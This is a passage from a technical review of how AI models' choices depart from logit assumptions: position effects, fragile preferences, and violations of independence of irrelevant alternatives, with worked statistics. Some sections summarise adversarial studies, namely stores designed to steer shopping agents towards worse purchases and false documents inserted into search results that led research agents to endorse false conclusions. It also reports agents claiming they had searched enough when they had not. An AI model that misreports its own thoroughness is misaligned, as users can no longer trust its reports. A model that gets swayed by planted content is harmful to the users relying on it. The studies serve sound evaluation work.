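The gap between the first two columns of numbers ranges from 2.4 to 12.6 percentage points. It would be the same in every row if place, price and sentence each added a fixed amount of log-odds, so the influences don't simply add up. The part that varies may be the effect of price. When price matters less, it takes a larger premium to cancel the same position effect. One percentage point of price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds by about 1.1 when neither product had an extra sentence, but by only 0.3 when one had the 10,000-customer claim.

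For the four most influential sentences, the researchers directly tested whether the effect of price depends on position and found no clear sign that it does. They had only six product pairs, so their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate dependence.

The gap was much larger for Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. The claim of 100,000 customers was worth more than 26% when the product came first and 4.2% when it came second. The combined figure of 15.4% doesn't describe either position well.

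The low-stock sentence also shows why a 50% share need not mean indifference. At a premium of 1.6%, GPT-4o chose the low-stock headphones half the time when the two orders were combined. But it would have been evenly split at a premium of 6.1% with those headphones first and 0.9% with them second, so at 1.6% it leaned towards them when they came first and against them when they came second. Buecheler and colleagues also cite the extreme case of a model that always takes the first item, which would also produce a 50% share across both orders. Interpreting a 50% share as a tie therefore requires checking the results for each order separately.

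### Good options and bad options

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that the position effect changes when both options improve by the same amount. Neither the additive nor the first-item model accounts for this. In both models, only the difference in quality between two options matters, so improving both staplers equally should leave the position effect unchanged.

One study tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all now several generations old, on job applicants' résumés and on paint colours for a child's room. It sorted the options into four tiers of quality and compared only options from the same tier, in every order. All three models favoured the first option when the options came from the best tier and the second when they came from the worst, but they switched at different tiers. For colours, GPT-4o mini favoured the first option in the top two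 tiers, Claude 3 Haiku only in the top tier, and Llama 3 8B in the top three.

With three options, some models favoured the middle one. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini always chose the middle colour in the second-worst tier. Llama 3 8B split its choices in the second-best tier evenly between the first and last colours. No single ranking of the three positions fits all these results, so a logit model would need separate position terms for each tier.

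One possible explanation is that models look for reasons to accept a good option and reasons to reject a bad one, but the experiment doesn't test this. Whatever the cause, a correction for position estimated on strong résumés could push the results for weak ones further in the wrong direction.

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the two log-odds removes the position term, even if that term differs from pair to pair, as long as it adds to content within the pair. Designs that save calls by taking the position term from other pairs, such as the circle of three staplers, lose this protection against differences between pairs.

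### Fragile preferences

Yin and colleagues also asked whether order only breaks ties or can override a real preference. At temperature 0, all three models chose colours almost entirely by position, with the same position winning at least 98% of the time within each tier. This is another case of separation, which hides any preference between the colours, so the researchers repeated the comparisons at temperature 1.

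They illustrate the idea with two options worth 5 and 5.1, where standing first adds 0.2. Without noise, whichever option stands first wins. If random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, the weaker option wins 62.5% of the time when it stands first, and the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it stands first. Averaged over both orders, the better option wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals a preference that didn't show without noise.

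The researchers call a preference *robust* if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0. They call it *fragile* if the order determines which option wins at temperature 0, but one option wins more often at temperature 1. If neither option wins more often, they classify the model as indifferent. Eight of the 12 combinations of model and colour tier showed a statistically significant preference at temperature 1. In one résumé comparison, the model chose one candidate 60% of the time and the other 40%.

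This is good evidence that order does more than break exact ties. An employer who runs the model at temperature 0 will sometimes get the candidate who is weaker by the model's own standard because of the order of the files. The preferences that order overrode were modest, though, and the dominance pairs in the portfolio study suggest that order doesn't override large ones. "Indifferent" can also mean that there were too few calls to detect a small preference.

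### Not looking and not liking

A model can fail to choose an option low on a list because it evaluated the option and chose another, or because it never evaluated the option. These two causes are hard to tell apart when all the options are in one prompt. But a shopping agent that has to open a product's page to read the details leaves a record of which products it inspected.

Suppose an agent opens the first listing in 90% of sessions and the fifth in 45%, and buys each product in a third of the sessions in which it opens the listing. The first product is then bought in 30% of sessions and the fifth in 15%. A logit fitted to the purchases would give first place an advantage of ln 2, or 0.69, over fifth, although the agent was equally likely to buy either product once it had opened the listing.

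Wadi and Ma separated inspecting products from choosing one in their 7,000 shopping sessions and compared the agents with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did. Both groups were less likely to inspect lower-ranked products, but rank made less difference to the agents. The agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, a pattern not seen in the human data. The weaker position effects at higher reasoning effort appeared at the choice stage.

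Reasoning doesn't always reduce the position effect. In a side experiment, Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The position term grew in magnitude in all four, including from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. The models also responded more strongly to expected returns, so part of the increase reflects more decisive choices. After dividing by the return coefficient to remove that part, all four models were still more sensitive to position when they explained their reasoning. For the Llama model, being option A had the same effect as about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without an explanation and about 14 with one. Asking a small model for an explanation is evidently not equivalent to the adjustable reasoning effort that Wadi and Ma studied.

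A capable model can also stop looking too soon. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in stores designed to steer them towards worse products. In its hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its high setting failed 50 times. Every time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the user's requirements but was not the best one available. In 200 reviewed sessions from the wider benchmark, agents often said they had searched enough, whether they went on to succeed or fail, so such statements are a poor guide to how thoroughly they searched. A position term fitted to these purchases would be very large, but it would be little evidence of how the agent compares products it has seen.

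### When rank hardly matters

Order within a list can also have almost no effect. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and then write a report. They gave the agents 100 research tasks and inserted up to three documents supporting a false conclusion into a list of search results. They placed the documents at the front of the list, at the back, or according to their relevance to the query. The study covered two agent frameworks, each with three models.

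On average, the final report endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2% of cases with the false documents at the front, 65.5% with them spread by relevance and 64.5% with them at the back. No combination of framework and model varied by more than 6 percentage points. Without false documents, no report reached the false conclusion.

Rank probably mattered little here because a research agent can use everything it finds, whereas a shopping agent has to pick one product, so each option competes with the others. Each search returned only ten results by default, few enough for the agent to process them all. The false documents also agreed with one another, and some described things that don't exist, such as an invented software feature, which the genuine results might never have mentioned. The result therefore shows that rank matters little when an agent reads the whole list and combines what it finds,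 but the same agent might still be influenced by order if it had to choose one document.

When the documents appeared mattered far more than their rank. Reports endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of cases when the documents appeared in the first search and in 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report, even though they were then at the end of the last list. Zhu and colleagues suggest that early documents had less influence because later research could challenge or displace them. Arrival order also mattered more than list order in Microsoft's simulated market.

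## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and whether language models obey it

The conditional logit assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. People often violate IIA, so there is no reason to assume that language models obey it.

### How people break the rule

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, trace the best-known objection to IIA back to the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Transport researchers know it as the red bus and blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and then a blue bus is added that differs only in colour. Under IIA, the car and the red bus must keep even odds, and the blue bus is as attractive as the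 red one, so each gets a third of the trips and driving falls from 50% to 33%. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and splits the other half between the two buses. The car is then twice as likely as the red bus, when before they were equally likely.

The psychologist Amos Tversky generalised the point in 1972. A new option takes its share mainly from the options that resemble it, which researchers call the *similarity effect*. In Tversky's model, *elimination by aspects*, the chooser picks one feature at random (important features come up more often), discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. A commuter who thinks of privacy is left with only the car, while one who thinks of low cost is left with both buses and picks between them at random. When each feature comes up half the time, the car gets 50% of the trips and each bus gets 25%.

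Other exceptions depend on how the options compare with one another. Suppose a shop can stock these four staplers:

| Stapler | Price | Star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 | 4.0 |
| Better | $16 | 4.6 |
| Decoy | $18 | 4.5 |
| Premium | $24 | 4.9 |

If the shop adds the decoy to Basic and Better, nobody has a reason to buy it, because Better is cheaper and better rated, though the decoy is still better rated than Basic. Huber, Payne and Puto found in 1982 that adding such an option makes people favour the one that dominates it, here Better. This is the *attraction effect*. Adding Premium instead makes Better the middle choice rather than the expensive one, which can also make people favour it. This is the *compromise effect*, which Simonson studied in 1989.

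The attraction effect can even break a weaker rule, *regularity*, under which adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. A random-utility model can reproduce the bus example if the two buses' utilities share the same noise, but it can't reproduce a rise in Better's share unless the utilities change when the decoy is added. If they don't change, then whenever Better beats both Basic and the decoy, it would also have beaten Basic alone.

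*DeepHalo* (2026), which presents a neural network for modelling choices, uses a formula that covers all such changes. The utility of option *j* on a menu is

*V*ⱼ(menu) = *v*ⱼ + Σ *v*ⱼ(*k*) + Σ *v*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) + …

where *v*ⱼ is the option's own value, *v*ⱼ(*k*) is what the presence of option *k* adds to it, and *v*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) is what *k* and *l* add jointly. IIA holds if every term after the first is zero. In the attraction effect, the decoy's term in Better's utility is positive. With eight products, each product has 127 of these extra terms, so there are many ways to violate IIA.

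### Why the softmax formula does not guarantee it

The *softmax* formula, which turns a language model's token scores into probabilities, guarantees independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) only within one prompt. Adding an option changes the prompt, and neither the formula nor ordinary training requires the scores of the existing options to shift by the same amount.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis-length study of how to evaluate generative AI, reports that models repeatedly broke the rule on the World Values Survey. It illustrates this with a question about the importance of family. Removing the answer "not at all important", which had almost no probability, might lower "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise "not very important" from 7% to 15%. The ratio between those two answers would fall from 12 to 5. The drop in "very important" would also break regularity, because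 removing one answer should not make another less likely. These figures are only an illustration and don't show how large the shifts usually are.

A system can guarantee IIA by scoring each option in a separate call and then converting the scores to probabilities. Other systems depart from IIA by design. One is Laya, a small open model that Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) tested at Intel in *Rigel-Ladon*. Laya reads a text and all the options in one pass, and the options' internal representations can influence one another. The software then divides the scores by a temperature that depends on the number of options. In one test of the released version, the average gap between the scores of the correct option and a fixed rival was 5.3 with two options and 6.0 with ten. The temperature fell from 1.91 to 1.00, so the output log-odds of the correct option over the rival rose from about 2.8 to 6.0.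 Most of that rise came from the temperature setting.

### How researchers test for it

Luce suggested comparing the odds between two options when they appear alone and when a third is also available. He estimated that a convincing answer would take thousands of choices, according to Seshadri and Ugander. If the pair is evenly split, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2 shift in the log-odds requires about 1,570 choices from each menu, or more than 3,000 in total.

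Economists usually have only existing records, with no way to show people a smaller menu. In 1984 Hausman and McFadden proposed a test that works on such records. The researcher fits the conditional logit to all the data, then drops one option along with every trial in which someone picked it, and refits. If IIA holds, the two sets of coefficients should agree apart from chance. For a single coefficient, the test statistic is

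*H* = (*b*reduced − *b*full)² / (variance of *b*reduced − variance of *b*full)

Suppose the price coefficient is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.02 on the full menus, and −0.30 with a standard error of 0.04 on the reduced menus. *H* is then 0.01/(0.0016 − 0.0004), or 8.3. If IIA held, *H* would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time in large samples, so the test rejects IIA.

This test and similar ones perform poorly in practice. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations by Fry and Harris in which typical datasets were far too small for the theory behind the tests to apply. Cheng and Long later found that the tests often rejected IIA when it was true, even in extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false.

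Seshadri and Ugander prove a minimum for the number of choices a test needs if it has to detect any possible violation of IIA across a given collection of menus. This minimum grows in proportion to √*d*, where *d* is the sum of the menu sizes. If the collection contains every possible menu of two or more items, *d* is about 5,100 for 10 items and 10.5 million for 20, so doubling the number of items multiplies the minimum by about 45. If it contains only pairs, the same doubling roughly doubles the minimum. The minimum grows with the collection because IIA can fail on one menu and hold on all the others, and a test can't detect a failure on a menu it never samples.

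Targeted tests of IIA are much easier to run on language models, because a researcher can give a model the same pair of options with and without a third as often as necessary. Such a test can firmly establish that IIA fails, but a pass shows only that the model obeyed IIA on the menus tested.

### One added option

In October 2026, Rajput and colleagues published a large targeted test of Jev, the TypeSafe model that outputs probabilities instead of text. They registered five hypotheses and froze their materials and analysis code before taking any measurements. The study took 299,463 calls and cost $6.79.

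Jev classified 2,500 short texts: 1,000 messages from bank customers, 1,000 requests to a digital assistant and 500 news articles. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev rated highest in a preliminary run. The researchers then offered Jev A and B alone, and again with one of five third options. They measured how much the log-odds of A against B changed, focusing on the 647 texts where both labels had received at least 5% in the preliminary run. They averaged every comparison over both orders of A and B.

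Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so an apparent shift could be noise. Taking the absolute size of the shift makes this worse, because noise in either direction then counts as a change. The researchers therefore ran every menu twice and calculated

*y* = Δ² − (*n*₃² + *n*₂²)/2

Here Δ is the measured shift, *n*₃ is the difference between the two runs of the three-option menu, and *n*₂ is the same difference for the two-option menu. If the true shift is 0.3 and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, Δ² averages 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.11. The squared differences between runs average 0.02 each, so the correction subtracts 0.02 and leaves 0.09, the square of the true shift. The researchers averaged *y* over the texts and took the square root to get a typical shift.

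The table gives the results in log-odds (the paper calls the units *nats*). A positive average shift favours the correct label.

| Third option | Typical shift, bank messages | Typical shift, assistant requests | Average shift, third option last | Average shift, third option first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from another subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random label | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
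| Label similar to A | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Label similar to B | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

Noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17. All ten typical shifts are statistically significant, including those caused by labels from another subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability. A shift of 0.20 would change a probability of 70% to 66% or 74%, and a shift of 0.52 would change it to 58% or 80%. Jev's top choice changed less often. On the bank messages, a paraphrase as the third option changed the top choice for 15% of texts, and the other third options changed it for 5–6%, compared with 1% between identical calls.

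Adding a label similar to B lowered B's probability, as the similarity effect predicts, but a label similar to A, when listed last, had no detectable effect on A's. Rajput and colleagues also treat the drop in B's probability as evidence against an attraction effect, but a similar label is not a dominated decoy, and they leave proper decoy tests to future work.

A similar label or a paraphrase had a larger average effect when it came first. The third option's position therefore changes how much it alters the odds between the other two. A fixed position term can't represent this, because it affects only the option in that position.

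### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

In this study, the paraphrase comes closest to the blue bus in the red bus/blue bus problem. The table compares Jev's average probabilities with the predictions of Luce's rule and elimination by aspects.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| After, according to Luce's rule | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
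| After, according to elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| After, measured | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, close to what elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the wrong answer's combined share, where elimination by aspects predicts half. In log-odds, the correct label gained 0.365 on the original wrong label, about halfway between the predictions of Luce's rule (no gain) and elimination by aspects (ln 2, or 0.69). The correct label also lost 0.11 against the two wrong labels combined, where Luce's rule predicts a loss of 0.69 and elimination by aspects predicts no loss. Jev is much closer to elimination by aspects on that measure, though neither theory describes it exactly.

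If Jev handled products the way it handled labels, a seller who listed the same stapler twice under different wording would gain less than two percentage points of sales, compared with about 17 under Luce's rule. The study did not test products, so this is an extrapolation from its results on labels.

### Longer menus

In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues kept A and B at the top of the list and added as many as 253 other labels. The typical shift grew each time the list doubled in length.

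| Number of options | Typical shift, unrelated labels | Typical shift, labels from the same subject | Accuracy, unrelated labels | Accuracy, labels from the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

A shift of 1.02 in log-odds would turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 87%. Labels unrelated to the text distorted the odds more than plausible ones did. With 255 options, the unrelated labels also shifted the log-odds against the correct label by 0.31 on average.

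Options affected one another only within the same question. Putting up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions in the same call changed the average probability of A by less than 0.06 percentage points, so a longer prompt is not enough to explain the effect.

Unrelated labels hurt the correct answer in Jev, but Khan and colleagues found that longer menus helped it, on average, against a given wrong option in Laya. They fixed one wrong option as the rival and added others one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The correct option's score lead over the rival grew with each doubling of the menu, by 0.24 to 0.54 in the released model and by 0.80 to 2.07 in a version they had trained further. The larger figures partly reflect that version's scale. Its software divides all scores by 5, so the change in the output log-odds is 0.16 to 0.41.

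They also asked Laya about each pair of options separately and used IIA to predict its answers on the largest menus of 12 or 24 options. IIA predicted Laya's accuracy fairly well, to within 4.7 percentage points of the measured value, but it predicted the probability of the correct option poorly, with an average error of 9 to 23 points. The evidence comes from one family of small models and from texts that another AI had written and labelled.

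### The cost of obeying the rule

Jev can also answer a separate yes-or-no question about each option. When Rajput and colleagues used it this way, adding options changed the ratio between two "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 in log-odds. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate overall than giving Jev the whole list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% with separate questions and 84.9% with the whole list.

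Two other models show the same trade-off. Kev-4B scores each option independently, and a base version of Qwen3.5-4B received all the options in its prompt. The accuracy figures cover only texts for which Jev had no clear preference between A and B.

| Model | Typical shift from one added option | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy, 255 options with unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
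| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B nearly satisfied IIA, but its accuracy fell the most as the list grew. A model that scores each option independently is more likely to overrate a wrong label when there are more options, while a model that processes the whole list together can compare the labels. Violating IIA can therefore contribute to a model's accuracy.

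Qwen is the only ordinary language model of the three, and its shifts were the largest. But it is a small base model that did little better than chance on these texts, so we can infer little from it about how badly a leading model would violate IIA.

### A third portfolio that nobody should want

Better evidence on well-known language models comes from Buchanan and Foster, who added a third portfolio to their pairs. It had a lower expected return and a higher risk than either of the others, so it gave no reason to prefer one of them. They measured the change *D* in the log-odds between the original two, after correcting for position, and converted it to an index:

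*I* = 2 / (1 + exp(|*D*|))

The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. All twelve models scored below 1. The table converts each model's average index to a shift in log-odds, and the model's average shift is at least this large. The last column divides that shift by the effect of one percentage point of expected return on the model's log-odds.

| Model | IIA index | Shift in log-odds (minimum) | Equivalent in points of expected return |
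|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.12 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.32 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
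| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Many of these shifts are large. A shift of 1.7 in log-odds would turn an even split into 85 to 15, but it would affect a strong preference less, lowering 98% to about 90%. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable while their strength is not.

The index is a misleading ranking of the models because it ignores scale. Llama 3.1 8B ranks best on the index and Gemma 4 worst, but everything in the menu, including expected return, has a small effect on Llama's scores. Relative to the effect of return, the useless third portfolio affects Llama more than twice as much as it affects Gemma.

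Scale is only part of the explanation, though. Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to respond to utility differences at scales of 1, 2 and 4. The index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then to 0.50. Quadrupling the scale alone would have lowered it only to about 0.80.

The open-weight results have no sampling noise because the researchers read the scores directly. For GPT and Claude, they estimated the odds on three-option menus from 50 answers each, and they don't report a noise correction like the one in the Jev study. If a model is evenly split and both the two- and three-option menus get 50 answers, noise alone would lower a perfect index to about 0.84. Noise could therefore explain some of the GPT and Claude shortfall, but probably not GPT-4o's 0.30.

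Position bias and IIA violations are only weakly related in Buchanan and Foster's figures, although they write that models with a strong position bias also violate IIA most. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the IIA index and their index of equal treatment for identical portfolios is about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for instance, has the worst possible score for identical portfolios and one of the best for IIA. Correcting for position therefore may not remove menu effects.

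Training can reduce the violations. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a set risk preference, they penalized it for changing the odds between two portfolios when a dominated one appeared, and for other inconsistencies. Measured relative to expected return, the shift in odds fell from 4.2 points in the original model to about 0.1 in a nearly risk-neutral version and 0.6 in a more risk-averse one. They tested the trained models only on portfolios, so the improvement may not carry over to other choices.

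### The odd one out among tools

Li and colleagues found one of the largest menu effects in a recent model in their tool experiment. Gemini 3.5 Flash's coefficient for a fuller description was 3.50 when one of three email tools had a fuller description, but fell to −1.83 when two of them did. IIA requires the coefficient to stay the same.

If the two tools with the same description split the appeal of a single tool, as in the bus example, the coefficients would differ by 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. The actual difference is 5.33, so Gemini picked the tool that stood out far more often than such splitting would predict.

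### Decoys

Evidence on classic decoys is mixed. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites work by Itzhak and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions showed the attraction effect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect in a direct comparison with people.

Their study covered 501 people and a *digital twin* of each, which was a language model given the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and told to answer new ones as that person would. Every person and twin made three imaginary purchases from text descriptions of price and quality: one from a pair, one from a menu with an attraction decoy, and one from a menu designed to produce a compromise effect. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans. The researchers wrote new descriptions so that the model could not have seen them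 in training.

| Effect on choosing the target option | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction decoy | +0.18 (significant) | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Compromise option | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.54 (significant) |

The figures are coefficients in a logit-type model, and the target is the option that should be chosen more often when the extra option is added. People showed the attraction effect, but only those who took longer to choose showed a compromise effect. The twins showed no attraction effect and a reversed compromise effect. The extra option made them less likely to choose the middle one, which suggests that the menu still affected their choices.

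The missing attraction effect is less informative. The twins chose the target much more often than people did overall, so a decoy had little room to increase the target's share. The prompt also asked the model to imitate a particular person, including that person's "cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". The result therefore shows that these simulations failed to reproduce a human effect, but it is weaker evidence of how the same model would respond to a decoy when shopping for a user.

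Other features of the prompt can shift choices even when the options stay the same. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) varied contextual cues across 12 open and commercial models and found substantial effects on choice rates in all of them. The leading models remained highly sensitive to context, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased that sensitivity. These results give little reason to expect that larger models or more reasoning will make an option's utility independent of its context, although the study did not test IIA itself.

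## What violations of independence do to the estimates

A conditional logit still produces the usual coefficients and standard errors when an AI model's choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The violation can distort a coefficient that a researcher then interprets as a preference or a position effect.

### A copy of one option

Suppose a model picks staplers A and B half the time each when a shop offers only those two. Some menus also contain a copy of B, the same stapler described in different words. The copy takes its share only from B, so the model picks A 50% of the time and B and the copy 25% each. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of a wrong label to Jev's options, the right label kept nearly all its probability, which is close to this pattern.

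A's log-odds against B are 0 in the pair and ln(50/25), or 0.69, in the menu of three. A researcher who knows that B and the copy are the same product would give them the same utility, set it to zero, and estimate a single utility *a* for A. Maximum likelihood makes the predicted number of picks for A equal the actual number. With equal numbers of the two menus, this requires

½ × exp(*a*)/(exp(*a*) + 1) + ½ × exp(*a*)/(exp(*a*) + 2) = ½

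The solution is exp(*a*) = √2, so *a* is 0.35. The fit predicts that the model picks A 58.6% of the time from pairs and 41.4% from menus of three. The average of the two predictions is correct, but each is wrong by 8.6 percentage points.

The estimate *a* depends on *s*, the share of menus that contain the copy, and *x* = exp(*a*) solves *x*² + (1 − 2*s*)*x* − 2 = 0.

| Share of menus with the copy | Estimated log-odds for A over B | Predicted share for A in a pair | Actual share |
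|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.17 | 54.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 58.6% | 50% |
| 75% | 0.52 | 62.8% | 50% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 66.7% | 50% |

The chooser is the same in every row and only the copy's availability changes, but that change appears in the fit as a content preference for A. Conditioning on the menu removes the effect of unequal availability only if the odds between two options are the same across menus, and adding the copy changes those odds.

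The researcher can find the problem by fitting each kind of menu separately, which gives estimates of 0 and 0.69. With about 130 trials of each kind, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A false advantage for first place

Now suppose that A happens to stand first in every menu of three and second in every pair. The researcher adds a position term *g* for first place. In the pair, B has the benefit of first place, so A's log-odds against B are *a* − *g*. In the menu of three, A has it, so they are *a* + *g*. The fit therefore has to satisfy

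*a* − *g* = 0

*a* + *g* = 0.69

Both terms come out at 0.35. The fit reports a preference for A and an advantage for first place, and neither exists.

This case is worse than the previous one because the fit is perfect. The fitted model predicts 50% for A in both menus and 25% each for B and the copy, so comparing predictions with picks cannot reveal the problem, however many trials the researcher runs. Real systems could create a weaker version of this link between order and menu. For example, a search engine that moves near-duplicates to the bottom of its results would put other products higher whenever duplicates are present.

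Shuffling the order independently of the menu removes the false position effect. A then comes first in half the pairs and a third of the menus of three. The option in first place wins as often as it would if position had no effect, so the estimate of *g* is zero in a large sample. The estimate of *a* is still 0.35, because the copy lowers B's share in every order.

### Which estimates survive

The logit's averages can be correct even when IIA is false. In the example, the fit gives the right overall share for A across the menus the researcher used, in the proportions used. Randomised comparisons are safer still because they don't need a logit. If a researcher shuffles the products and whichever is listed first is chosen 10 percentage points more often than the rest, that difference is an experimental result about those pages. The shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues support this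 kind of conclusion about pages of eight varied products.

An effect averaged across menus can still differ from the effect in every actual menu. Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured or avoided a tool with a fuller description depending on how many of the other tools had one, so a developer deciding whether to write a fuller description needs a separate estimate for each kind of menu.

#### Forecasts for new menus

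Forecasts depend much more heavily on IIA. The lecture notes *Discrete Choice Models* (Imbens and Wooldridge, 2007) give the example of three restaurants in Berkeley. The expensive Chez Panisse has 10% of the customers, the similar Lalime's has 25% and the cheap Bongo Burger has 65%. If Lalime's closes, the logit model splits its customers between the other two in proportion to their shares, so Chez Panisse ends up with 13% and Bongo Burger with 87%. Imbens and Wooldridge find it more plausible that Lalime's customers would go to Chez Panisse, which would then have about 35%, while Bongo Burger would stay at about 65%.

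The logit would fit the original market shares perfectly, so a good fit to existing menus is weak evidence that it can predict the effect of removing an option. Forecasts of AI models' choices have failed in the same way when tested. Khan and colleagues could not reliably predict probabilities on long menus from answers about pairs, and Allouah and colleagues' coefficients greatly underestimated how often GPT-4.1 chose the better-rated of otherwise identical listings.

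#### Rankings pooled over unlike menus

The fitted ranking can be wrong even if nobody uses it to forecast. Suppose a third stapler, D, appears only in pairs with B and wins 60% of the time, while A appears only in menus with B and its copy and wins 50% of the time. Relative to B, the fit gives D a utility of ln(60/40), or 0.41, and A a utility of 0.69. It therefore ranks A above D and predicts that A would win 57% of direct contests between them. But D should rank above A, because the AI model likes A and B equally and prefers D to B.

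Violations of independence are likely among software tools because developers often publish near-identical ones. A tool whose rivals have many duplicates will look better in a pooled ranking than an equally good tool whose rivals have none. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing tools on the same menus or by giving every tool the same mix of competitors.

#### Estimates from sampled options

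When a menu is too long to process, researchers sometimes keep only the chosen option and a random sample of the others. *Logit Estimation*, a set of course slides based on Train's textbook, explains that if every option has an equal chance of being sampled, the usual fit is still consistent, meaning that it approaches the right answer as the data grow. The fit is less precise than one that uses full menus, and unequal sampling requires a small adjustment.

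The shortcut relies on IIA because the researcher analyses menus that the chooser never saw. In the copy example, suppose there are equal numbers of two-option and three-option menus, and the researcher cuts each three-option menu to the chosen option and one random other. The two-option menus stay the same. In the shortened menus that pair A with B or its copy, A is the chosen option two times out of three. When these are pooled with the original pairs, A is chosen four times for every three times B or its copy is chosen, so the estimate is ln(4/3), or 0.29, compared with 0.35 from the full menus. If IIA held, the two estimates would agree in a large sample.

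Comparing the two estimates is therefore an easy way to check the assumption, although it can't show the cause of any difference. Most menus in AI experiments are short enough for researchers to analyse in full.

### Models that let some options be closer substitutes

The logit fails in the copy example because it treats the noise in B's utility and the noise in the copy's as independent. Economists have developed several models that relax this assumption. *Nested logit* is the simplest. The researcher sorts the options into groups, called nests, and lets options in the same nest share some of their noise. The value of a nest is

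(Σ exp(*V*ⱼ/*ρ*))^*ρ*, summed over the options in it

The probability of choosing a nest is its value divided by the sum of all the nests' values, and the choice within the nest follows an ordinary logit with utilities *V*ⱼ/*ρ*. According to Imbens and Wooldridge, the correlation between noise terms in the same nest is approximately 1 − *ρ*. When *ρ* = 1, the correlation is zero and the model is the conditional logit. Train (2009) points out that testing whether these correlations are zero is therefore a test of the logit, in *GEV*, a chapter on the wider family of models that includes nested logit.

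In the copy example, A forms one nest and B and its copy form the other. With all utilities at zero, A's share in the three-option menu is 1/(1 + 2^*ρ*). This share is one third when *ρ* is 1 and approaches one half as *ρ* approaches zero, so a small *ρ* correctly leaves A at about 50% in both menus. Jev's average shifts after the paraphrase imply a *ρ* of about 0.23, which would make the paraphrase a close but imperfect substitute for the original label.

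Fitting all the parameters at once is awkward because the log-likelihood can have more than one peak. Imbens and Wooldridge describe an easier but less precise two-step method. The first step fits an ordinary logit to the choices within each nest, which estimates the coefficients divided by *ρ*. The second calculates the logarithm of the sum of exponentials for each nest and uses it as a feature in a logit for the choice between nests, where its coefficient is *ρ*.

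The researcher has to choose the nests in advance, and the results may depend on that choice. The choice is easy for two listings of the same stapler but much harder for email tools that share some fields and differ in others. IIA still applies within each nest.

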